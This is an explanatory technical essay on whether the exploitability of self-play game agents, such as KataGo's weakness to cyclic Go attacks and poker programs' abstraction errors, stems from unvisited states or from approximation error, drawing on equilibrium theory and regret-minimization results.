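# Do exploits of self-play game agents come from unvisited states or from approximation error?

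## Self-play, exploits and the two explanations

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against current or past copies of itself. Many of the programs that have beaten leading human players at Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II and poker used self-play. The best-known result came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined self-play with several other methods, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul (for the history, see Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Most of these programs later lost to opponents who played oddly or very simply.

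Go gives the clearest example of the puzzle. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and it also lost to an author who is a novice. It beats KataGo with the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a loop of connected stones and KataGo misjudges how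 much danger the loop is in. An expert player on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

One explanation is that KataGo's training never included positions like the ones the attacker sets up. The other is that its network misjudges such positions even when training includes them. More varied training games would fix the first problem but not the second.

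### How self-play training works

KataGo's neural network takes in a board and produces two kinds of output. The policy network gives a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimates who will win. (In KataGo these are two branches of one network.) Before each move in a training game, the program uses both to search ahead. It grows a tree of future positions one at a time, starting from the current one. On each pass it walks down the tree, and at its own turns it steps from position x to the next position c that has the highest value of

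V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average of the value network's estimates over the positions examined so far from c onward, and P(c) is the probability the policy network assigned to the move leading to c. S counts the positions examined from a given point onward, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the move with the lowest value of V(c) minus the same bonus. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position and the search updates the averages above it. The number of positions examined before a move is called the visits, and more visits mean stronger play. At the end of the search, the program picks its move at random, weighted towards the moves whose branches grew largest.

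Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the game then becomes training data. The policy network learns to imitate the search's move choices, and the value network learns to predict who won. The updated network plays the next games. Search and network together play better than the network alone, so imitating the search should improve the network, and a better network improves the search.

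This loop largely determines its own training data, and Plaat describes self-play methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from. KataGo's training adds some variety from outside, such as handicap games and randomised rules, but most positions still enter the data because two copies of the program reached them by playing moves they rated highly. The term P(c) also narrows the search, because a move to which the policy network assigns a very low probability gets few visits, even if it is strong.

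### Best response and exploitability

The best response to an agent is the strategy that scores highest against that agent while the agent stays fixed. Exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond what perfect play would allow. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ as

½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

where J is the first player's expected score, the maximum runs over every strategy π₁′ the first player could use, and the minimum over every strategy π₂′ of the second. The score under perfect play cancels out, which leaves the average of what the two best responses gain. Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, and an agent that plays rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly. Always playing paper wins 60% of rounds against it and loses 20%, for an average of 0.4 points. Perfect play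 would yield zero, so the agent's exploitability is 0.4.

Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states (a state is a complete game situation, called a position in board games). But as Wang and colleagues note, an attacker that wins gives a lower bound. If the two sides swap colours evenly, a perfect player would win half its games against another perfect player, so the attacker's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at roughly 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50. The definition also makes the puzzle somewhat less strange, because a best response only has to beat one opponent and doesn't have to be good at Go in general.

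It is still strange that self-play left such a large weakness. Murphy observes that in two-player games where both sides see everything, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own. Practical training falls short of the idealised version somewhere, and the two explanations differ on where.

### The case for each explanation

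Coverage is how often training reached the states that some opponent could force. The argument that poor coverage causes the exploits is that both players in a self-play game share one network, so neither is likely to make moves that the network rates poorly. The attacker makes such moves from the start. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Two copies of KataGo would seldom reach the resulting positions, and without losses from them, training does not correct the value network. Easy exploits on the program's usual paths tend to disappear during training, so the ones that survive should lie off those paths. Murphy points out that an equilibrium does not even specify what to do after a sequence of moves that it never produces. A true equilibrium would still leave an opponent nothing to gain there, however.

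Wang and colleagues offer this explanation for another of their attacks, in which an adversary trained only to beat a fixed victim, KataGo playing without search, gets it to pass too early and lose on the score. They conjecture that the resulting games are "very different from those seen during the victim's self-play training". In support, they report that near the end of these games the adversary's own network predicted the outcome with a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's. The adversary's network is a smaller relative of KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers against 40, so a network of that type can learn to judge these positions. But it had to learn only one style of game against one opponent, while KataGo's network has to judge these positions along with everything else in Go.

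The rival argument is that the network's judgements are limited by its fixed number of weights and its fixed way of passing information across the board. David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesises that when stones form a loop, information travels around it and the network cannot detect when it has returned to a point already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. If so, the fault lies in how the network computes liberties, and training on more games with loops might teach it little more than a list of exceptions. The limit is clearer in some poker programs, which train on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar situations or leaves out some actions. Once an abstraction has merged two hands, no amount of training within it will make the program play them differently.

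A coverage error is a mistake that disappears once the same agent trains on enough states of that kind. An approximation error is a mistake that remains despite such training, because the network or abstraction fits or generalizes wrongly. KataGo probably once had both. It made mistakes in some very complicated openings, and adding a large collection of variations to its training fixed this. It also misread ladders, which are long chases across the board. A hand-written routine fixed this by working out ladders and giving the network the results.

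Evidence from Go supports both explanations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a Go program on a quite different type of network and found that it too lost to cyclic attacks. They named self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They also concluded that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes even after training on many examples, which looks more like approximation error.

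### What "unvisited" can mean

The coverage explanation has to be about kinds of position, meaning sets of positions that share some feature of the board, rather than exact positions. The KataGo version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from 56.6 million games and about 2.9 billion rows of data, each row a position with its training targets. In the later part of training, a full search examined about 1,500 positions per move, and counting these raises the total to a few trillion, or about 10^12. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^172 possible board arrangements. Almost every middle-game position KataGo faces is therefore new to it, including those in games it wins, so newness alone cannot explain a loss. For kinds of position, there are three cases to separate.

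Training may never have included a given kind of position. Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves across the board's diagonal, probably comes close to this case, since training typically leaves it out. Wang and colleagues programmed a mirror player and found that it did badly against KataGo once KataGo examined as few as four positions per move. Over a long game, some ordinarily good move tends to break the symmetry, whether or not the program recognizes the mirroring. A gap in training coverage therefore produces an exploit only if the network's usual way of playing also fails there.

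Alternatively, the agent may have seen a kind of position only rarely in training and extrapolated wrongly from the rest. Cyclic groups are very uncommon in normal play, so KataGo presumably learned to judge groups from vast numbers without loops and applied the same rule to the few with them. Both explanations partly fit this case, because training on more cyclic groups might correct the rule, and so might using a network that extrapolates differently from the same games. By the definitions above, it is a coverage error if training on more cyclic groups is enough to correct it.

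In the remaining case, the agent misjudges a kind of position that is common in training. Ladders are a likely example. In a ladder, the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one reply that keeps up the threat. The pattern repeats diagonally, often for dozens of moves, until it reaches the edge or other stones. Ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns, yet many Go programs still misread them, even with thousands of search visits per move. Wang and colleagues don't count the ladders in training games, so their frequency there is inferred from how common they are in Go. Another old fault, overlooking the imminent capture of a very large group, falls somewhere between rare and common because it appeared in slightly unusual surroundings.

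### Four tests and a condition

Four experiments bear on which explanation is right. The two explanations lead to these expectations:

| Test | If it is a coverage error | If it is an approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Count training visits to the kind | Few or none | Possibly as many as for kinds the agent judges well |
| Add such positions, keep the network | The mistake fades, also in examples held back from training | The mistake persists, or fades only in the examples supplied |
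| Change the network, keep the training method | The new network makes the same mistake | The mistake goes away or changes form |
| Add search | Gains where the search can read to the end of the fight | Much the same, with larger gains if the errors are scattered |

Counting how often a kind of position appeared in self-play is most informative when the count is high, because lack of exposure is then a poor explanation for the exploit. A low count doesn't settle which explanation is right, since a kind of position can be both rare and hard for the network.

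Adding positions to training is the test closest to the definitions. The usual method is the seeded start, a training game that begins from a chosen position instead of the normal opening. If the mistake persists, it is always possible that the victim had too little seeded training, so the experimenter needs to report the amount and whether the mistake was still shrinking when training stopped. If the old adversary stops winning, the victim may only have learned to counter that one opponent's strategy, so it also needs to be tested against a new adversary trained to beat it.

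For the third test, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Failure in both types of network makes the training a more likely cause but doesn't prove it, since a feature of the board can be hard for both designs.

Search is the least useful test for telling the two explanations apart. It replaces the network's judgement with calculation only as far as it reaches. If every position between the current one and the capture is of a kind the network misjudges, averaging its estimates over them gives the same wrong answer, whether the misjudgement came from unvisited states or from approximation error. Wang and colleagues searched some positions with up to one billion visits. Such a test can show whether the errors are scattered, in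 which case averaging cancels many of them, or common to all positions of that kind.

All of this depends on how broadly one defines a kind of position, and a defender of the coverage explanation can save it by narrowing the definition. After KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary, and it won again with a loop in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The defender can reply that training had not covered side loops, and can say the same of oblong loops if the next attack uses one. If each position eventually counts as its own kind, the explanation fits every possible loss. A defender of the approximation explanation can instead widen the kind to "large groups", which surely appeared often in training.

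A fair test therefore defines the kind of position before retraining starts, using a feature that anyone can check on the board, and holds some examples back. Both human judgement and the network's behaviour can guide the choice. Tseng and colleagues describe the differences between the cyclic attacks they found as subtle to humans, who find them about equally easy to defend against. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one or two stones in cyclic positions to break the loop, while leaving the safety of every group and the best next moves unchanged. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the board dramatically differently. The closed loop itself therefore affects the network's evaluation, which makes it a reasonable kind to use in testing both explanations. Researchers still need to measure how many loops, and how varied a set, the same network must train on before a new adversary can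 no longer win with one.

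## What game theory predicts about rarely visited positions

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, an average score that the first player can secure against any opponent and that the second player can stop the first from exceeding. The strategies that secure it are also interchangeable, as *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) recounts, so an agent doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent has in mind. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write the guarantee as

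v(π₁\*, π₂) ≥ v(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ v(π₁, π₂\*)

where v is the first player's expected score, π₁\* and π₂\* are equilibrium strategies, and π₁ and π₂ are any strategies at all. By the left-hand inequality, the first player's equilibrium strategy scores at least the value against every opponent, including one who plays moves that no sensible player would choose.

An equilibrium strategy must play well enough in every state that an opponent's moves alone can bring about. Otherwise, an opponent could head there every game and push the strategy's score below the game's value. But the guarantee covers only the total score, so it constrains individual moves only loosely. The strategy can play badly in states that its own earlier moves always avoid. It can also fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. For example, in a game that perfect play would draw, it may answer a blunder with a move that only draws.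 Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, call this freedom away from the usual path of play a major deficiency of Nash equilibrium.

### A move that self-play stops choosing

A game with two decisions shows how training can lose even the weaker guarantee. The opponent moves first. Move A ends the game in a draw, worth 0. After move B the agent replies, winning 1 point with the right reply and losing 1 point with the wrong one. If the agent finds the right reply with probability r, an opponent who plays B scores 1 − 2r on average. The opponent scores 0 under perfect play, so the agent can't be exploited as long as r is at least ½. Even an agent that picks its reply by coin toss is therefore playing an equilibrium strategy. If r is below ½, the agent's exploitability is 1 − 2r.

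In self-play, one network plays both roles. Early in training, r rises towards 1, B starts to lose, and the network chooses it less often. Suppose the network initially chooses B in half of its games, and this share halves after every 1,000 games. On average, B then appears in 500 of the first thousand games, 250 of the next thousand, and so on, for a total that never passes 1,000. After the first 10,000 games, the expected number of further games with B is less than one, however long training continues. A slower decline helps only somewhat. If the chance of B in game n is 100/n, B appears about 230 times between games 10,000 and 100,000, and another 230 times over the next 900,000 games.

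Whether r changes in the meantime depends on how the agent stores it. In a table with a separate entry for each state, r stays where training left it. In a neural network the same weights serve every position, so updates made for other positions, such as the many that would follow A in a real game, can shift the reply to B. If r drifts from 0.99 down to 0.2, an opponent who always plays B earns 0.6 points a game. In self-play, where B might come up once in 10,000 games, the opponent's gain averages 0.00006 points a game, far too little to notice. The network still rates B as a losing move when it plays the opponent's side, so self-play returns to B only if enough stray trials of B correct that rating.

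*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes this kind of trap in general terms. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player plays a best response to its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. Beliefs about other paths can stay wrong indefinitely because play never reaches those paths. In the example, the opponent plays A because it wrongly believes that the agent still knows the reply to B. The resulting game records are identical to those of a true equilibrium.

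The obvious remedy for wrong beliefs about rarely visited positions is to experiment. According to *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (2015), wrong beliefs matter more among impatient players, who have less to gain from trying unusual moves, while very patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that no equilibrium would produce. Common training methods are closer to the impatient case. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that scored well, can systematically neglect states that are hard to reach. Forcing some random moves fixes the two-decision game, because if B is played in at least 0.5% of games, a million games contain 5,000 or more examples. It helps much less with a trap that takes several moves to set. If ten odd moves in a row each have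 a probability of 0.5%, all ten occur together about once in 10²³ games, whereas an attacker plays them every time. Many different sequences may lead to the same kind of position, so that kind of position is less rare than any one sequence, but a long plan that needs consistently odd moves will still very rarely arise by chance.

Game theorists have a related remedy. Reinhard Selten proposed judging strategies as if every player's hand trembled, so that each move has some small probability and every state is reachable. Farina and colleagues built an algorithm that enforces such minimum probabilities. It found strategies that played substantially better in positions off the usual path, and it converged about as fast as the best standard methods. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists a version in which only the opponent trembles,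 which fits a sound agent facing an attacker who plays oddly. However, these methods work on the full game tree, which is far too large in Go.

### Which states the data must cover

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked what a fixed collection of recorded games must contain before any algorithm can learn an equilibrium from it. For a single agent in a fixed environment, it is enough that the records cover the best strategy. With two players, the records must cover each player's equilibrium strategy paired with every strategy the other player could use, not just the equilibrium pair. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration. The records cover a pairing if every combination of state and moves it can produce has some chance of appearing in them.

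Their proof uses two games of a single simultaneous move. The first player picks a row and wants a high number, and the second picks a column and wants a low one. The games differ in one cell:

| | Column b₁ | Column b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Row a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁, and in game 2 it is a₂ against b₂. If an algorithm has unlimited data on every cell except a₂ against b₁, its data include both equilibria, but it cannot determine which game it is in. For any strategies it outputs, the two players' best responses would together gain at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. Cui and Du note that the result also holds when the players take turns, as in Go.

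Records of the two-decision game in which the opponent always plays A have the same gap. They cover the equilibrium but not what happens when the opponent plays B against the agent's equilibrium strategy. The condition requires games in which the agent answers B with the right reply, but not games in which it answers with the wrong one, because an agent that knows a safe reply doesn't need to know how bad the alternative is.

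Cui and Du also show that unilateral coverage is sufficient, by means of an algorithm that is deliberately pessimistic. For each player it shades its estimates against that player, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the records contain the state and moves in question. A rarely tried move therefore has to look very good before the algorithm relies on it. When players take turns, the combined gain of the two best responses shrinks in proportion to

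√(C\* · S · H³ / n)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of recorded games, S the number of states and H the length of a game. C\* compares how often one of the required pairings reaches a given state and moves with how often the records do, and takes the largest such ratio. If B appears in one recorded game in 10,000, an opponent who always plays it makes C\* at least 10,000. The algorithm then needs about 10,000 times as many games for the same guarantee as it would with a C\* of 1.

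Self-play training does not need to cover every state. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the first player picks one of several hard puzzles. For all but one of them, the second player can end the game at once in a tie. Solving these decoys cannot raise the score that the first player can guarantee, because a sensible opponent would end the game first. Learning algorithms that assume the best about unexplored states may try to solve the decoys anyway. The useful measure of coverage therefore counts only the states that an opponent could force.

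If each player makes ten moves with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible games, and fixing one player's replies reduces that to 10¹⁰. Halving the exponent in Go would still leave far more positions than any training run could visit. Cui and Du's theorem also treats every state as a separate table entry, so nothing learned about one state applies to another. A network has to generalize between states, which can introduce errors.

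### How error and coverage multiply

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bound the damage when a learner's estimates are imperfect. They study algorithms that alternate between two steps: choosing the best moves according to the current value estimates, and re-estimating the values on the assumption that the opponent responds as well as possible. With plain averages as the measure of error, and after many rounds, their bound becomes

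L ≤ (2γ · C · ε + C′ · ε′) / (1 − γ)²

The loss L is how far the final strategy falls short of perfect play when it meets a best response, averaged over the starting states. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a payoff t moves in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The error ε is the largest average error in any round, where a round's average error is the mean absolute difference, over the training states, between the fitted values and the values an exact calculation would have given. ε′ is the corresponding figure for errors in choosing moves, and it is zero if the algorithm always picks the best move according to its estimates.

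Let c(j) be the largest possible ratio between the chance of being in a state after j moves and that state's share of the training data, across all states and everything both players might do. The coverage coefficients C and C′ are weighted averages of c(j), with weights proportional to j · γʲ for C and (j + 1) · γʲ for C′. If the players can reach a state that training never includes, the ratio is infinite and the bound sets no limit on the loss. Requiring training to include every reachable state is stricter than Cui and Du's condition, because it applies even to states that the players could reach only by cooperating.

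Suppose a network's value estimates are wrong by 1.0 on 0.1% of training states and exactly right on the rest. Its mean error is only 0.001 on the training data, but 1.0 against an opponent who always reaches the misjudged states. If the opponent reaches those states in the same proportions as training did, each state is 1,000 times as common in the opponent's games as in the training data, so the mean error is also 1,000 times as large. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, an error of 1.0 means evaluating a lost position as a won one.

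The arithmetic is the same whether the mistake comes from poor coverage or from a limit of the network. A share of 0.1% also does not mean that the positions are unvisited, since 0.1% of KataGo's 2.9 billion rows of training data would be 2.9 million positions.

Low frequency and limited capacity can also cause an error together. Training adjusts the weights to reduce average error, so a kind of position that makes up 0.1% of the data has little influence on them. Suppose the network has an error of 1 on these positions and none elsewhere, and can correct the mistake only by adding an error of 0.002 on all other positions. Correcting it would raise the average error from 0.001 to about 0.002, so training would not correct it. If these positions made up 10% of the data, correcting the mistake would lower the average from 0.1 to about 0.002, so training would correct it. By the definitions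 used so far, this is a coverage error because adding more such positions removes it, although a larger network might have corrected the mistake without adding error elsewhere.

### Strategies that cycle or fade

A third possible explanation is that training keeps moving from one strategy to another without producing agents that are harder to beat. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, which has a single state that every game visits. Three probabilities describe any strategy exactly, so neither unvisited states nor approximation error can explain an exploit. But if each new agent trains only to beat the last one, the agents cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new agent beats its predecessor in every round, but every agent has an exploitability of 1. Cui and Du mention that, more generally, performance may decline when each agent tries to improve against the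 others' current strategies.

Cycling is a more plausible explanation in games with hidden information than in games without it. Perolat and colleagues note that optimal strategies need no randomness in games where players take turns and see everything, such as Go. A Go agent could therefore in principle settle on one way of playing, though it might still drift between styles during training. In poker and StarCraft, which hide information, a good player often has to mix strategies. An agent that favours one mixture too heavily can be countered, and that counter can be countered in turn.

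Forgetting is a related failure. In the two-decision game, r drifted because the agent had learned the right reply but lost it after B dropped out of the training games. Forgetting makes visit counts harder to interpret, because training may have reached a kind of position often over the whole run but almost never recently. Testing the attack on copies of the agent saved earlier in training can help identify forgetting. If an old copy withstands an attack that beats the final agent, and no general difference in strength explains the result, the agent has probably forgotten something. If no copy withstands the attack, the agent probably never learned the answer. Putting the old positions back into training should repair forgetting, as it would a coverage error, even when the full training record already contains many examples of them.

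### What the convergence proofs assume

Proofs that self-play reaches an equilibrium rule out these failures by assumption. The oldest concerns fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. The proof requires exact best responses and an average that weights every past round equally, which prevents forgetting. The result applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep cycling through the three moves in longer and longer runs, while the average frequency of each move approaches one third. A program that trains mostly against its latest version and then plays with its final network lacks exact best responses, equal weighting of past rounds, and an averaged strategy.

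Regret minimization, the basis of many strong poker programs, rests on a similar result. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. If both players' average regret falls to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The usual version for games with many moves, counterfactual regret minimization, runs a separate learner at each information set, a group of states that a player cannot tell apart. Its basic form goes through the whole game tree in every round, so it would calculate what B could have earned against the agent's current reply even in rounds where the opponent never plays B. If r fell below ½, the opponent's regret for avoiding B would grow, and the opponent would eventually play B again. Self-play that learns only from the moves it makes lacks this correction.

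Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, also point out that if regret measures only how far the combined result of a learner's two sides is from the game's value, it can be low without either side being near an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock draw every round, which matches the game's value, but either would lose every round to an opponent who plays paper. Zhou and Wei's method occasionally has one side play a response to the other, to cover moves that the main pair might not make.

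*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* proves that policy gradient methods converge when both players keep making some random moves and one learns much more slowly than the other. To get within ε of an equilibrium, the proof uses learning rates proportional to ε¹⁰·⁵ and ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring game-dependent constants, the slower player's learning rate is about 30,000 times smaller. The analysis also relies on its own coverage coefficient, which compares the states a player needs to see when facing a best-responding adversary with the states where training games begin.

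Proofs for learners that generalize across states must also limit approximation error. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) explains that the problem is intractable in general without further assumptions. Its theorem assumes that the functions available to the learner can closely approximate, at every state, the equilibrium values and the values of each candidate strategy against its best response. This excludes a network that cannot represent some kind of position. The learner also trains against an exploiter, a second agent that seeks out its weaknesses. Under these and some further conditions, the number of games required doesn't grow with the number of states, but the algorithm can't be run efficiently.

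### What theory leaves open about a particular network

None of these results can settle whether a given network lost because of coverage or approximation. Perolat and colleagues' bound is too loose for that. With γ at 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. Even with perfect coverage and a mean error of 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 19.8, in a game whose results might range only from −1 to 1. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is highly sensitive to γ. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) adds that it is unclear whether the bound applies accurately to least squares, one established way of fitting the values.

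For exact positions in Go, the coverage coefficient is effectively infinite. Grouping positions into kinds makes it finite, but any prediction then depends on how well the network generalizes within each kind, which the coefficient doesn't measure. KataGo's success against Mirror Go also suggests that a large coefficient doesn't imply a weakness.

Recorded games also give unreliable estimates of exploitability. Abe and Kaneko's method for estimating it from such records searches for best responses only within a set of strategies chosen in advance. If the best attack lies outside that set, even a perfect estimate will be too low. Their proofs also require that no strategy under consideration make a move vastly more often than the recorded players did. An attacker who relies on moves that self-play almost never makes violates this condition.

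A network may have enough weights to represent the right answer and still not learn it from the games it trains on. The proofs can assume that a good approximation exists, but nobody knows how to check whether a trained Go network is accurate at every position.

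## Poker programs, where the two errors can be measured apart

Poker programs are easier to check for errors than Go networks. Many store their strategy as a table, so their designers know exactly which situations they merged and which bets they left out. In smaller kinds of poker, a computer can also calculate the exact best response to a program's strategy.

Most of the evidence comes from two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three options. In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. Researchers measure losses in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), where the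 big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) cites a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

### How counterfactual regret minimization works

Most of these programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe it as repeated self-play between two regret-minimizing learners. Each player starts with an arbitrary strategy. In every round, CFR goes through the game tree and calculates how much more each action at each information set would have earned than the player's current mix of actions. It adds these differences to running totals, and in the next round the player chooses actions in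 proportion to their positive totals. The final strategy is the average over all rounds.

Regret can be calculated by hand in Kuhn poker, a toy game played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the only possible bet is one more chip. Suppose the agent holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. The opponent is equally likely to have been dealt the king or the jack, and it currently bets every king and half of its jacks. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack. Weighted by how often each case arises, folding is worth −1 × (0.5 + 0.25) = −0.75 and calling is worth −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.5. If the agent currently calls half the time, its mix is worth −0.625, so its regret is 0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding. If this is the first round of training, the agent will call every time in the next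 one. Bluffs then start to lose money, so the opponent bluffs less. Once it bluffs with a third of its jacks, calling and folding are worth the same.

The weights in this calculation depend on the deal and the opponent's strategy, but not on the agent's own probability of passing with the queen. CFR therefore keeps improving the agent's answer to the bet even in rounds where the agent never passes. If the opponent never bets at that point, the weights are zero and the answer doesn't change. As in the two-decision game, the opponent starts betting again because of its own regret once the bet would be profitable.

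The inventors of CFR proved that after T rounds a player's average regret is at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof covers only the game that CFR is given, however, and CFR has to store numbers for every information set. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ of them. Even after removing symmetries between suits, Bowling and colleagues calculate that a plain implementation would need 262 terabytes. For years, poker researchers therefore ran CFR on an abstraction and used the result in the real game.

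### Merged hands and missing bets

Card abstraction sorts hands into groups called buckets, usually by their current strength and their chance of improving. The program has to play every hand in a bucket the same way, and any mistake this causes is an approximation error.

Action abstraction limits the training game to a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all-in (every remaining chip). When an opponent bets some other amount, the program translates it to a similar bet from that set. For example, it might treat a bet of five chips into a pot of four as a bet of four, and from then on its record of the pot is wrong. Training never included the states that follow the real bet. If adding the bet to the training game fixes the mistake, the mistake came from unvisited states.

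Designers usually apply the abstraction to both players, so the program trains against an opponent who also can't tell the merged hands apart and never makes the missing bets. These limits on the opponent matter more than the limits on the program itself.

### Finer abstractions that gave weaker strategies

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the common assumption that a finer abstraction gives a stronger strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a six-card game (two jacks, two queens and two kings) with one private card per player, one shared card and two betting rounds. It is small enough to solve exactly, with or without abstraction. They solved many abstract versions and calculated how exploitable the first player's strategy from each was in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

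The versions below all represent the shared card only as matching or not matching the program's private card. They differ in how they represent the private card.

| Private cards the program merges | Training opponent has the same abstraction | Training opponent has no abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Queen and king | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| Jack and queen | 272.2 | 69.0 |
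| None | 359.9 | 55.2 |

When both players could tell jacks from queens, the strategy's exploitability rose from 272.2 to 359.9. Finer distinctions always helped when the opponent was unabstracted, and Waugh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They also gave the program the full game while leaving its training opponent with the coarse view of the shared card. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 491.0, even though the program could represent perfect play.

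Betting showed the same pattern more starkly. Programs were much more exploitable when they had not faced some bets in training, but being unable to make some bets themselves added very little. In a no-limit version with 12 bet sizes, a program whose only bet was all-in had an exploitability of 5.7 if it had trained against an opponent with every bet size, and 238.0 if its opponent could also only go all-in. A program with every bet size reached 390.4 after training against an opponent with only pot-sized and all-in bets.

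A small example from the same paper shows how filling one gap in training coverage can make an agent more exploitable when other gaps remain. The program chooses between actions A and B, playing B with probability p. It earns 7 against the opponent's action a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. The most it can guarantee against all four is 5.33, at p = 0.89. Suppose it trains against an opponent who has only a and b. Any p of at least 0.625 then guarantees 7 in training, the maximum, and even the worst of these strategies guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Adding c to the training opponent's actions moves the equilibrium to p = 0.55. That strategy guarantees only 3.27 in the full game, because guarding against c leaves the program more open to d, which is still missing from training.

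Part of the problem is that an abstract game can have many equilibria, some much less exploitable in the full game than others, and solvers do not select for the safer ones. Waugh and colleagues therefore also computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstract card game, and the reversal remained. With the training opponent's abstraction held fixed, the program's lowest exploitability was 273.8 when it merged jacks and queens and 357.7 when it kept them apart.

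### Exact exploitability in limit hold'em

Leduc hold'em is tiny, and until 2011 nobody could check whether programs for full-size poker had the same problems. Computing a best response in limit hold'em by visiting every state would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues developed a faster method that steps through only what both players can see, the bets and the shared cards, while tracking the probability that the opponent holds each of up to 1,326 possible hands. It can then evaluate all of a player's hands together instead of repeating the same lookups for each. They also merged situations that differ only by a swap of suits and divided the work into 24,570 independent parts. The calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

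Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had measured exploitabilities ranging from 135 to 422 mbb/g. Match results revealed little about how exploitable a program was. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was exploitable for 300 mbb/g, yet it beat the least exploitable program by only about 3 mbb/g.

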